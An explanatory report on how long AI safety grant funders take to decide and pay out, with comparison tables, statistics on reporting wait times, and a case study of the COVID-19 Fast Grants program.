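# How Fast AI Safety Funders Decide on Grants for New Projects, and What Speed Costs

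## What happens between applying for a grant and being paid

AI safety is research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Outside AI companies and universities, philanthropic grants fund much of this work. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), while the smallest programs give a few hundred dollars for computing time. Someone with a new project applies to one or more of these funders and then waits anywhere from a few days to about half a year. Funders use part of that time to make a better decision, but for the rest of it the application sits in a queue.

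New projects in this field are usually small. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants to individuals and young organizations from 2017 until it announced its closure in August 2026. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund published, lists lightly fictionalized applications at the edge of acceptance: one researcher wants $60,000 for six months of work on deception in language models, three people want $65,000 to spend three months building a benchmark, and someone with a full-time job wants $6,000 to work weekends. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field and also funds them, has made even smaller grants. *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that most of BlueDot's first 77 quick grants paid for computing and model access, typically a few hundred dollars each. BlueDot's Seed Grants, listed in its *Grants* page, run from $20,000 to $200,000 and cover the first six to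 twelve months of a new project or organization.

Most of this money pays salaries, so a delay of even a few weeks matters. The $60,000 stipend is $10,000 a month, so each week of waiting either uses up about $2,300 of the researcher's savings or delays the project by a week. Unlike an established organization, a new one has no reserves to live on while a funder decides, and the people involved face other deadlines: a job offer lapses, a PhD place needs an answer, or the second member of a two-person team has to give notice somewhere. EA Funds, the organization behind the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, argues that applicants who cannot get money in time may settle for the PhD or the secure job, and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all. EA Funds is arguing for its own program, but individual cases do fit the argument. *Uncommon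 career advice*, by someone who ran the field-building organization AI Safety Support, describes running out of money while still waiting for a decision. By then, it says, even a yes would not have kept the writer on the project beyond that one grant.

### Ways of handing out the money

With rolling applications, people apply whenever they like and the funder decides case by case. This suits applicants who can't choose when they need money, but the funder has to judge each application without knowing what will come in next week.

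In a grant round, the funder collects applications until a deadline and then decides on them together. Evaluators can compare projects, and applicants know when to expect an answer, but someone who has an idea the day after the deadline has to wait for the next round. The Long-Term Future Fund ran three rounds a year, switched to rolling applications under a chair appointed in 2021, and returned to rounds in early 2025. Its successor accepts applications all year.

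A regrantor is a person who awards grants on their own judgement from a budget provided by a funder or platform. Manifund, a platform where people publicly post projects for donors to fund, gives its regrantors $50,000 to $400,000 each, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. A regrantor can find a project and approve it without a committee, so the outcome depends heavily on who the regrantor is.

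A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) puts the usual fee at 5 to 15% of revenue. The sponsor keeps legal control of the funds, and a project that needs its approval for expenses can be delayed even after the grant arrives.

### The stages of a grant

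Funders draw the lines in different places, but nearly every grant goes through application, sorting, evaluation, decision, due diligence, contract and payment.

**Application.** The funder decides how much the applicant has to write. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* describes a form that takes about 15 minutes. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation at the largest funder takes around 20 hours of the potential grantee's time, most of it after first contact. In a grant round, an application that arrives early is not reviewed until the deadline.

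**Sorting** an application takes minutes. Someone checks whether it is in scope and, if so, assigns it to an evaluator. The delay comes from applications waiting for that check, and it grows when one person handles many of them. The funder has full control over this wait. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's departing chair, describes evaluators who generally worked three to ten hours a week beside their main jobs, and a chair who had become a bottleneck by assigning applications to them.

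**Evaluation.** An evaluator judges whether the plan is good and whether the applicants can carry it out. Guidance that Coefficient Giving published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, lists the usual methods as written follow-up questions, a call, and advice from outside experts. Each requires waiting for someone to reply, so the funder and the applicant both affect how long evaluation takes. Coefficient Giving's investigations typically take one to three months, or four to six for complex or multi-year commitments. The process takes 20 hours of the applicant's time, so the applicant spends most of this period waiting.

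**Decision.** Someone with authority over the money approves or rejects the application. At Coefficient Giving, senior staff often decide within one to two weeks of receiving the investigator's write-up. Elsewhere, the application may wait for a meeting, a second signature, or money. A fund that takes rolling applications and is short of money has a reason to delay a good proposal in the hope that donations arrive. *Uncommon career advice* proposes fixed rounds, with fundraising tied to them, partly to remove that incentive.

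**Due diligence.** Before money leaves the account, the funder or its bank of record checks the grantee's identity and legal status, the intended use of the funds, and sometimes past conduct. Coefficient Giving generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own legal checks and could in principle refuse. In practice more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving had conditionally approved went on to receive funding. So this stage hardly ever changes the answer, but it does take time: in 2024 the median ran from 22 days for individuals to 76 for universities outside the United States. (Coefficient Giving's heading counts these days from formal approval, its introduction to the same figures from the stage before, so the exact starting point is unclear.)

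How long the checks take depends on the kind of grantee and on the funder's legal position. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead writes in *Closing the LTFF* that many of the fund's unusual grants, such as those to individuals, companies and work close to policy, took disproportionate time. But Coefficient Giving paid individuals as quickly as it paid American nonprofits. Paying individuals is probably not inherently slow; some funders have a process for it, while others work one out each time. Grantees also contribute to the delay, since the funder can't proceed until they send their documents.

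**Contract.** The funder and grantee sign an agreement on the sum, the purpose and any reports the grantee owes. This is often quick, but it can stall over a clause. Outside AI safety, the humanitarian research funder Elrha allows around eight weeks from the award decision for due diligence and contracting together. In its *Onboarding process*, it warns that it may withdraw the money if the parties cannot agree.

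**Payment.** The last step is a bank transfer. Open Philanthropy's grants team generally could not process a grant in fewer than five business days, even when it was urgent.

### Decision time and time to money

*Decision time* is the number of days from submitting an application to getting a yes or no. For grant rounds, funders often count from the deadline instead, so readers have to check which they mean. *Time to money* is the number of days from submitting the application to the funds arriving in the grantee's account. Funders mostly advertise decision time, which is shorter.

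How long a grantee waits for payment can be unrelated to how long the funding decision took. In June and July 2025, EA Funds paused due diligence and payments for operational reasons while its evaluators continued assessing applications. Grantees whose projects had been recommended by 1 June had to complete due diligence by 10 June to be paid before processing resumed on 1 August. A grantee who finished on 11 June would have waited at least 51 more days, although missing the deadline by a day did not change their decision time.

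The Long-Term Future Fund's early 2025 round shows the usual gap. The fund set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March, and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April. That is 44 days from the deadline to a decision and 74 days to payment. If the researcher with the $60,000 stipend had started work on the day of the deadline, they would have covered about $24,000 of their own salary before the first payment.

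Only people who applied on the last day would have had those waits, however:

| Application sent | Days to a decision | Days to money |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January, held over for the round | 75 | 105 |
| 15 February, the deadline | 44 | 74 |
| 16 February, if the next deadline was 15 May | 132 | 162 |

The last row relies on an assumption, because the fund said only that its next round would probably follow after a few months. That row matters most to someone whose idea or job offer comes between rounds. The fund kept a fast track for urgent cases but warned that the bar there would be substantially higher, so an applicant in a hurry could get a faster decision by accepting a lower chance of funding.

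### How to read a stated time

All the dates in that timetable are targets. The fund announced them before it had seen the applications, and the word "most" means some grantees could be paid in May or later. Open Philanthropy's eight weeks for deciding most cases was also a target. Coefficient Giving's median of 22 days and BlueDot Impact's average of five days for its Rapid Grants describe past decisions. BlueDot's figure doesn't include the time after the decision, when the grantee still has to submit a claim and pass any required checks. It is therefore better compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's 44 days to a decision than with its 74 days to payment, although the 44 days is a target and the five days is a past average.

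Records can also mislead, partly because the median and mean can differ widely. If a fund answers nine applications in 20 days each and a tenth in 200, the median, the time by which half the applicants have heard, is 20 days. The mean is 38 days, though no applicant waited that long before hearing back except the one who waited 200. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing chair reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, and mentioned that a small number of applications had taken very long. The size of the gap deserves little weight because the periods differ and the chair called the mean very unstable, but a few very slow cases would raise the mean above the median in this way.

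The median wait is the better guide to how long an ordinary application takes, and the mean gives some hint of how long the slow ones take. Neither is much use to an applicant who has already waited longer than both. *Uncommon career advice* makes this complaint about stated averages, since an applicant who is five days past one cannot tell whether the answer is late or whether it is reasonable to send a reminder. A funder could address this by publishing percentiles. An applicant on day 35 who knows that 80% of people hear within 40 days and 95% within 90 can decide when to start worrying and whether to take another job.

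A funder that averages only its recent applications will underestimate how long it takes to decide, because the slow ones are still open and have no decision time to count. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. Early in an outbreak, people with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet, so they are missing from the data used to estimate how long an infection takes to produce symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for early COVID-19 that was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one.

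The same thing happens to grants. If a fund gets the same number of applications every day and decides half of them in 10 days and the other half in 60, the true mean is 35 days. If the fund counts only applications that arrived in the last 30 days, every one that has a decision is a quick one, so it reports a mean of 10. If it looks back 90 days, it includes the quick cases from the first 80 of those days but the slow ones from only the first 30, and the mean comes out at about 24. Both means are accurate for the applications already decided, but too low for applications as a whole. The error gets worse when applications are increasing, because recent arrivals then make up more of the sample. Charniga and colleagues report that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring the problem can cut the estimated mean by up to half.

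Applicants who give up also distort the record of decision times. *Uncommon career advice* says its author would now set a personal cut-off date and withdraw the next day if no answer had come. Each such withdrawal removes a slow case from the record or, if the fund counts it as a decision, makes the recorded time too short.

A fund can avoid both problems by selecting applications by the date it received them, far enough back that nearly all have an answer, and tracking every one to the end. For example, it could report in December on all applications received between January and June, giving the median, 80th and 95th percentile waiting times and the number of applications withdrawn or still open. Applicants could plan around those figures. A live average on a web page, with no dates attached, is much weaker evidence of a fund's speed, even if every decision it includes was quick.

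## How long AI safety funders take to decide

In late 2026, AI safety funders with an open application take from about five days to more than five months to answer. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants are the quickest. The main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund is at the slow end. The fund has organized grants since 2019, mostly with money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Its 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and it published its recommendations on 30 September, 161 days later.

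Several of the funders in between are new or little known. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, is a platform where funders share a pool of evaluators and split the cost of any project that more than one of them wants to support. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin started in September with €50 million from the investor Jan Beckers. The Falcon Fund is a $500,000 pot on Manifund led by one regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, computing power and desk space, mainly to people who will work from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Astralis Foundation ran *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* with Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. The call, which closed in October, sought work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

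The table's times for the Falcon Fund, GTR, the Transformative AI Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026.

| Funder and program | Grant size | Application | Stated decision time | Target or record | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 15 minutes | 5 days on average | record | none known |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | mostly $25,000–$150,000 | public proposal | about a week | target | none known |
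| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days on average | record | none known |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | 1–3 pages and a CV | first answer within 21 days | target | none known |
| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 45 minutes | about 4 weeks | unclear | none known |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically $10,000–$150,000 | online form | 6–8 weeks | target | fund warns of longer waits |
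| Astralis Foundation, middle powers call | mostly $100,000–$2 million | under an hour | first reply within 4 weeks, decision within 8 | target | last decisions due by 18 December |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | not published | four required sections | about 61 days from the deadline | target | no public results by day 70 |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building call | varies widely | hours rather than minutes | within 3 months | target | none known |
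| Foresight Institute | typically $30,000–$100,000 | online form | about 3 months from the deadline | target | not due until about 31 January 2027 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | about $549,000 on average | online form | 161 days from the deadline | record | none: promised for September |
| Schmidt Sciences, two calls | not listed | proposal | summer 2026 | target | no awards announced by 1 November |

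### Averages, limits and first replies

These times measure different things. BlueDot's 5 and 12 days are averages, so some applicants wait longer. Coefficient Giving's three months is meant as an upper limit, so most applicants should wait less. GTR aims to reply within 21 days, but the reply may be an invitation to a call, and Manifund lists no time for the steps after that. The Astralis funding call gave four weeks to a first reply and eight to a final decision. If GTR's final decisions also take about twice as long as its first replies, its applicants would wait about six weeks.

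BlueDot doesn't say what period its averages cover, but it made nearly all its grants in 2026, so the averages mostly reflect recent practice. Because the process is so short, undecided applications can't distort the averages much unless a few take months.

Manifund's main platform has no decision time because nobody there has to decide on a proposal. A proposal gets money when a donor or regrantor chooses to give, which may be the same day or never. While Manifund's founder was writing *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* (Austin, 2024), a regrantor gave one of the projects in the post, an overview of AI safety research, the $8,000 minimum it needed. Another, a $6,400 study of the inner workings of language models, had raised nothing.

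A short form doesn't guarantee a quick answer. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applying takes a few minutes. Applicants describe their work, what they would do with funding, who is involved and some logistics, and they can keep editing after they submit. First-round applicants still faced a wait of about two months. The short form does save effort, which matters to someone applying to several funders at once.

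Some funders also make it easier to be considered by several funders at once, so applicants can wait for the first approval rather than for each funder in turn. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and took over open applications from the Long-Term Future Fund. Foresight may forward selected applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicant agrees.

A new project may also have to wait before it can apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires nonprofits to have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, and independent researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before they apply. Someone who starts looking for a sponsor in April could miss an April deadline and never appear in the fund's figures. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals and provides the sponsorship itself if their work qualifies as charitable.

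### Dates kept and missed in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had told applicants to expect the main round's results in September. It published them on September 30, despite a dispute that its chief executive says delayed some decisions. It then expected to pay grantees before the end of the year, so they could wait up to 253 days after the application deadline for their money.

The fund seems to plan on waits of this length. In 2026 it also ran three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Each had $2 million to $4 million, far less than the main round. Even for these, the fund promised results by the end of November, 145 to 173 days after their deadlines.

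Missing the deadline can make the wait much longer. An organization that applied to the main round on 23 April, a day late, went into the next round, for which the fund had set no date. If the fund repeats its 2026 calendar, that organization will hear on 30 September 2027, after 525 days. In the meantime it can still receive a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of the fund's budget holders. Most organizations get that money within a month of approval, though the fund doesn't state how long approval takes. Applicants who met the main round's deadline could know by 6 May, two weeks later, whether a Speculation Grant had guaranteed them a place in the round.

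Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August and expected to announce recommendations around 23 October. Its site still showed no results on 1 November, so the public announcement was at least nine days late. Lightcone Commons has since posted a report on the round. Successful applicants may have heard on time, since the prediction market company Manifold Markets said on 1 November that funders on the platform had decided to give it $275,000. Anyone who applied on 24 August has to wait about 113 days, until the second round closes in mid-December.

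The platform now aims for a round every month. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, said in September that he hoped to reach that pace in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. This looks ambitious, because with monthly rounds and a steady flow of applications, the average applicant would wait about 15 days just for the next cutoff. The second round's cutoff comes three weeks before the round closes, so monthly rounds on the same timetable would average about five weeks. For the average to fall to three weeks, either evaluators would have to finish within about a week of the cutoff, or the platform's direct grantors, who can approve money on their own between rounds, would have to handle a large share of the applications.

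Schmidt Sciences is the clearest case of a funder that seems to have decided late. Its call on trustworthy AI closed on 17 May and its call on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, closed on 26 May. It promised decisions on both in summer 2026. By 1 November, 168 and 159 days after the deadlines, it had announced no awards. It may have told applicants privately, as Lightcone Commons appears to have done, so only the public announcement is certainly late. A third call, on safety when many AI agents interact, closed on 9 August with decisions due in autumn, so it was not yet late on 1 November.

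The Transformative AI Fund says it responds in six to eight weeks, but its application form warns that responses are taking longer than usual. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit funder, has a similar warning on its program for people who make videos and other media about AI. Neither warning includes a new estimate that applicants could plan around. Nobody can yet check the Transformative AI Fund's times from its grants. Nearly three months after its August launch, it had published none, partly because the database it uses did not yet cover the third quarter.

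### Why the waits differ

Larger grants take longer to decide. BlueDot Impact's programs give the cleanest comparison because one organization runs them all. Judging by the totals on its page, the average Rapid Grant is about $3,200 and the average Career Transition Grant is about $63,000. Career Transition Grants are therefore about twenty times as large, and they take a little over twice as long to decide.

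BlueDot's Seed Grants average about $79,000, only a quarter more than its Career Transition Grants, but take about four weeks to decide instead of 12 days. The small difference in size can hardly explain the longer wait. A seed grant requires BlueDot to judge a plan, a team and an organization that may not exist yet, rather than one person and what they will do next. Some of the gap may also come from a cautious estimate, since "about 4 weeks" looks like a rounded figure that allows extra time.

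Between funders, size explains even less. The previous section's researcher, who wants $60,000 for six months of work, is asking for an amount that five of the programs in the table could pay. If each takes as long as it states, the salary the researcher has to cover while waiting varies by a factor of thirteen:

| Program | Stated wait | Salary to cover at $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Fund | 1 week | $2,300 |
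| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 12 days | $4,000 |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | 4 weeks | $9,200 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 8 weeks | $18,500 |
| Foresight Institute | 3 months | $30,000 |

These programs look for different kinds of projects, and the researcher would not fit all of them. Foresight, for example, wants projects that use AI as their main tool. But the amount of money is about the same in every row. By contrast, Astralis offered up to $2 million with a decision in eight weeks, faster than Foresight expects to decide on $30,000.

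The number of people who have to act before an applicant gets an answer varies more from row to row. One person leads the Falcon Fund. Foresight's staff read each proposal for fit and quality, send the strong ones to technical advisors, and may follow up with written questions or a call. Manifund counted fifteen evaluators on Lightcone Commons, where a round can't close until every participating funder has approved its own final allocation. When one funder changes its allocation, the others may change theirs in response. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve evaluators in its main round, and it requires them to at least skim every application that has received a Speculation Grant.

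Involving more people causes delay even if they all work at the same time, because the round can't finish until the slowest person does. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has a 90% chance of finishing within two weeks, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve finish in time is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. An organizer who wants to keep a promised date has to allow for late evaluators, and applicants with easy cases wait as long as those with hard ones. When reviews happen one after another, as at Foresight, the total wait is the sum of the time each one takes.

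The number of funders can also affect how long decisions take, though the evidence is thin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round was its first with two funders, after Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn. But the fund was already slow before he joined. Manifund applied in 2024 and waited about five months, compared with the two to three months it recalled from earlier years. It guessed that changes to the process had caused the slowdown.

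Grant rounds add the wait for the deadline to the decision time, but a funder can set a deadline and still assess applications as they arrive. Astralis did this for its call and encouraged people to apply early. This made it somewhat harder to compare proposals side by side, but the first applicants could hear back before the last had applied.

The effect of staffing on speed is less clear. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time people on AI safety, and counts 232 grants from it in 2025, or about three per person. Manifund itself made 144 with about two people. On those figures, Coefficient Giving has far more staff per grant, yet it is the slower funder. Its grants are also much larger, averaging almost $1.8 million against Manifund's roughly $42,000, and its staff investigate each one in depth. Hiring more grantmakers speeds up decisions only if the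 funder doesn't use the extra hours to investigate more.

Too few staff can still make a funder slow. A fund that received 20 applications a week and spent two hours on each would need 40 hours of evaluation a week. If its one evaluator had only 30 hours, the backlog would grow by 10 hours a week and reach 120 hours after 12 weeks. A new applicant would then wait four weeks before anyone opened the application, however easy it was to judge. The Falcon Fund, with one person in charge, showed only 17 proposals on its page six months after launch, so its one-week target has not been tested by much demand. The Transformative AI Fund also has one full-time grantmaker, but it is the successor to a fund that made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, and it is building its process while applications arrive.

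Losing one person can have a similar effect on a small team. Manifund estimates that two people at Schmidt Sciences work on AI safety. Michael Belinsky, who led the program, left in July 2026, after the deadlines for the first two calls but before the promised decision dates. By November the foundation had not named a successor. Schmidt Sciences has not said that his departure caused the delay, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

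The number of people involved and the calendar seem to explain more of the differences in speed than grant size does. The causes are hard to separate because funders tend to involve more people when they give more money, and because most of the figures are targets rather than actual decision times. Some programs pay similar amounts at very different speeds, which is the best evidence that much of the wait is a choice about process.

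### Is three months reasonable for $500,000?

In 2024, people on both sides of a grant application argued about the three-month decision time of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in the comments under Austin's post. The post discussed Gavin Leech's overview of AI safety research, for which he was seeking up to $17,600. Mathieu Putz of Open Philanthropy wrote that it planned to recommend $5,000 and that Leech could have applied through its call for projects that build capacity in the field.

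Manifund's side replied with reasons why someone like Leech would not have applied to Open Philanthropy. They had assumed that it mostly funded projects above $100,000 and that its form would take between three hours and two days to fill in. Three months also seemed too long to wait for such a small project.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the team made many grants below $100,000. Leech could have filled in the form in far less than two days, the grantmaker said, and the decision would probably have taken much less than three months, especially if the application had mentioned urgency. According to the form, most decisions would take three months or less if applicants replied promptly to questions, but anyone asking for more than $500,000 should expect the full three months, or longer in complex cases. The grantmaker thought three months was "more defensible" for those larger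 grants, but personally wanted faster responses in general. Manifund's side agreed about the larger grants and admitted reading "3 months or less" as "about 3 months".

The case for taking longer over a $500,000 grant is that a mistake wastes more money and careful review costs little by comparison. An investigation that takes $2,000 of staff time adds 0.4% to the cost of a $500,000 grant, but 40% to the cost of a $5,000 one. This is a good reason to spend more hours on the large grant, but a weaker reason to spend more months, because delay also holds up more work when the grant is larger. A one-year grant of $600,000 pays for $50,000 of work a month, so a three-month wait holds up $150,000 of work. A long wait is easier to justify when the extra weeks go into calls, references and follow-up questions than when the application is waiting for someone to pick it up.

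Even Manifund's staff, who work with grants for a living, mistook the maximum wait for the typical one. Less experienced applicants probably do the same, and some with small, urgent projects will not apply as a result. Stating separate decision times for grants above and below $500,000 before people open the application form would prevent most of this. As of November 2026, Manifund's bulletin still listed only one figure for the program, a decision within three months.

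### Government programs

Government funding is harder to compare because Manifund lists no decision times for it. AI Forge, a joint program of the US defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its second cycle asked for abstracts by 6 November 2026 and offered awards of about $1.5 million for one year. Only US universities could apply, so a new project outside one would need an academic partner before submitting an abstract.

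The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, funds research through its Alignment Project. The project pools more than £27 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. If the project doesn't state a decision date, an applicant would be wise to ask for one before turning down other money.

### Funders that take no applications

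Much of the money in AI safety comes from funders that don't take applications, so there is no decision time to compare. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't take applications for AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, finds most projects through its own research and had no open calls in November. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests outside specific calls, such as its call on middle powers. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but doesn't answer most of them, so applicants can't tell a slow reply from a rejection. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, has no open application either.

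Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion across the thirteen funders in its summary table. The six with a general application account for about $142 million of that, or less than 8%. The estimates are rough, some of the money is counted twice, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Coefficient Giving also takes applications through specific calls, although it finds most of its grants itself. Even with generous corrections, most of the money would still be outside the programs that anyone can apply to at any time.

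Funders who choose their own grantees can be fast. Longview said in *join 2000 people donating through the ecf*, an appeal for its Emerging Challenges Fund, that it could act on urgent opportunities within days, though it is now closing that fund. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time person. But these funders can act quickly only after they notice a project, and a founder has little control over when that happens. Manifund suggests that people seeking money from the Tactical Opportunities Fund post a public proposal on its platform, where the fund made 28 grants in the first ten months of 2026.

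## What the COVID-19 Fast Grants program did and what it shows

BlueDot Impact's five-day average is for grants of up to $20,000. In April 2020, Fast Grants offered scientists working on COVID-19 much larger grants, up to $500,000 each, and promised to answer within 48 hours. It gave more than $50 million in total to over 260 projects. Foundations and governments have since asked its founders how to copy it, so it matters how much of the speed came from good design and how much from the unusual situation.

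### Setting it up

The idea for Fast Grants came from a five-minute call between Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). They had found that leading coronavirus researchers were still waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on the new virus. They founded the program with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and it opened on 7 April 2020, about 10 days after the call.

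Ten days was enough partly because most of what the program needed already existed. Cowen ran Emergent Ventures, a quick-gr
 program at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Mercatus was already a charity that could accept donations and pay grants, and it took less than 3% for overhead. Anyone who first had to register a charity would need much longer. Cowen had also chaired Mercatus for 22 years, as Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* points out, so he had few people to persuade. Stripe supplied the software for applicants and reviewers. The Mercatus Center's launch notice, *Mercatus’ Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19*, put the starting fund at over $10 million.

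The application form took about 30 minutes. Applicants had to run their own lab or research program at an academic institution and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. The program made a few exceptions to the lab requirement, including one for Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies researchers with reagents. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* also lists a preference for cheap projects that would give results quickly.

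Twenty scientists, most of them early in their careers, reviewed the applications, led by Silvana Konermann, a biochemist at Stanford. Cowen then made the final decisions, as Piper reported in *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours* (2020). Grantees could spend the money on any COVID-19 research. In return, they sent a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and posted their papers publicly as preprints, before peer review.

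The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. In a retrospective for the venture capital firm a16z, they report receiving 4,000 serious ones in the first week and more than 6,000 over the life of the program. They stopped taking applications in less than a week because they had spent the money. By 21 April, the first $12 million had gone to 67 projects, fewer than one applicant in fifty, although Collison told Piper that the median application was "super strong". Faster reviewing would not have helped at that point because the program needed more donors. More donors did contribute, and the first call ended with about 130 grants.

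### How fast it was in practice

Some applicants waited longer than the promised 48 hours. The first grants took five days because the reviewers wanted to see how strong the average application was before they approved any. Jonathan Maguire, a professor of pediatrics in Toronto, applied on 6 April, got a yes 10 days later on 16 April, and had the money on 20 April, 14 days after applying (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*).

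Many applicants probably also waited longer than two days. Fast Grants counts more than 130 grants under its 48-hour promise, but Piper reported only 67 about a week after applications had closed. If that count was up to date, roughly half of the first-call grantees waited at least a week for a yes. The reviewers may well have liked those projects within 48 hours and then had to wait for donors.

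Even 10 days is much faster than the 200 to 600 days a decision typically takes at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. But a funder that wants to copy Fast Grants should treat 48 hours as a target that the program met only in its best cases.

The founders dropped the 48-hour target after three months. When they opened a second call on 12 July, they promised answers within 14 days. By then many of the obvious projects were under way and the science had advanced, so a closer look at each proposal was more often worth the time. They could still approve an urgent project at once. This change gets less attention than the 48-hour target but is probably more useful to other funders, because it shows the same people choosing a slower process once the first rush was over.

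### Four to eight minutes per application

The founders estimate that each of the 20 reviewers spent 20 to 40 hours reviewing. That is 400 to 800 hours in total for about 6,000 applications, or 4 to 8 minutes per application.

Konermann described the process to Piper as rigorous peer review that was "just accelerated", and at least three reviewers looked at every application that won money. Both can be true only if the reviewers dismissed most applications very quickly. If they rejected 5,000 after two minutes each, that would have taken 167 hours and left 14 to 38 minutes for each of the other 1,000, or about 5 to 13 minutes for each of three readers. A specialist can read a short form and glance at the applicant's recent papers in that time, but can't check the design of a clinical trial.

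The short form saved applicants far more time than it saved reviewers. At 30 minutes each, 6,000 applicants spent about 3,000 hours. If the form had taken 20 hours, they would have spent 120,000 hours, and about 96% of them would have received no grant, though a form that long would also have put many of them off applying.

The founders looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, and didn't require every reviewer's support. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 30% chance of winning strong support from any one reviewer, and three reviewers judge it independently. The chance that at least one backs it is 66%, compared with 22% for at least two and under 3% for all three. A funder that requires all three to agree will reject nearly all proposals of this kind, including those that would have worked.

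The rule also lets one reviewer's mistake through, and it can leave more supported projects than the program can fund. If three people had read each of the first 4,000 applications and had strongly supported only 5% of what they read, about 570 applications would have had at least one supporter. The program had money for about 130, so someone had to choose among the supported projects, and Cowen had the final say.

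The founders doubt that more reviewer time would have changed many decisions. They may be right, but they report no test of this, and one would have taken little effort. A second panel could have spent an hour on each of 100 applications without knowing the first panel's decisions, and the program could then have counted how often the two panels disagreed.

### What the recipients said

In 2021 the founders asked recipients how much the grant had sped up their work. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. The a16z article doesn't give the number of respondents. If a random 50 of the 260 recipients answered, the 64% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which would still leave a majority, so the sample size is not the main problem.

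The main problem is that recipients had several reasons to overstate the effect. They were answering a funder that had just helped them and might do so again. They also couldn't know what would have happened without the grant. A scientist with an application pending elsewhere in April 2020 couldn't tell whether it would be approved in September, and someone who already has the money has less reason to keep looking. Another lab might also have done the same work. Fast Grants funded both the Yale group that developed SalivaDirect, a widely praised saliva test, and a Toronto study to validate saliva testing, so the world might still have learned that saliva tests worked without the Yale group.

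The founders accept much of this. They write that most recipients might have raised the money eventually, and that Fast Grants didn't change when vaccines arrived. Their best guess is that it brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. That estimate is easier to believe than the 64%, though it is still the founders' judgement of their own program.

There is good evidence that scientists had no quick alternative. The SalivaDirect team couldn't get money quickly enough from its own school at Yale, even though the university's endowment was over $30 billion. In May 2020, Berkeley's press office reported that the NIH had not funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa who wanted to turn his viruses into a COVID-19 vaccine, told Borthwick that he couldn't use his cancer funding for this. He used a Fast Grant to collect preliminary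 data, which led to a major grant from Canada's health research agency. For a new project, getting far enough to convince a slower funder may be worth more than the first grant itself.

The largest grant went to the TOGETHER trial, co-led by Edward Mills of McMaster University. Fast Grants had already funded Mills for a separate project. The trial evaluated 11 treatments and found that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. Mills said that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial.

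The founders acknowledge that many other grants led to nothing useful, and they consider this normal when funding risky work. That is fair, but a program that chose badly would also have many failures. A success like TOGETHER shows that four to eight minutes per application can be enough to find an excellent project, but not how many better ones the reviewers missed among the roughly 5,700 they turned down.

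### The drug trials that stalled

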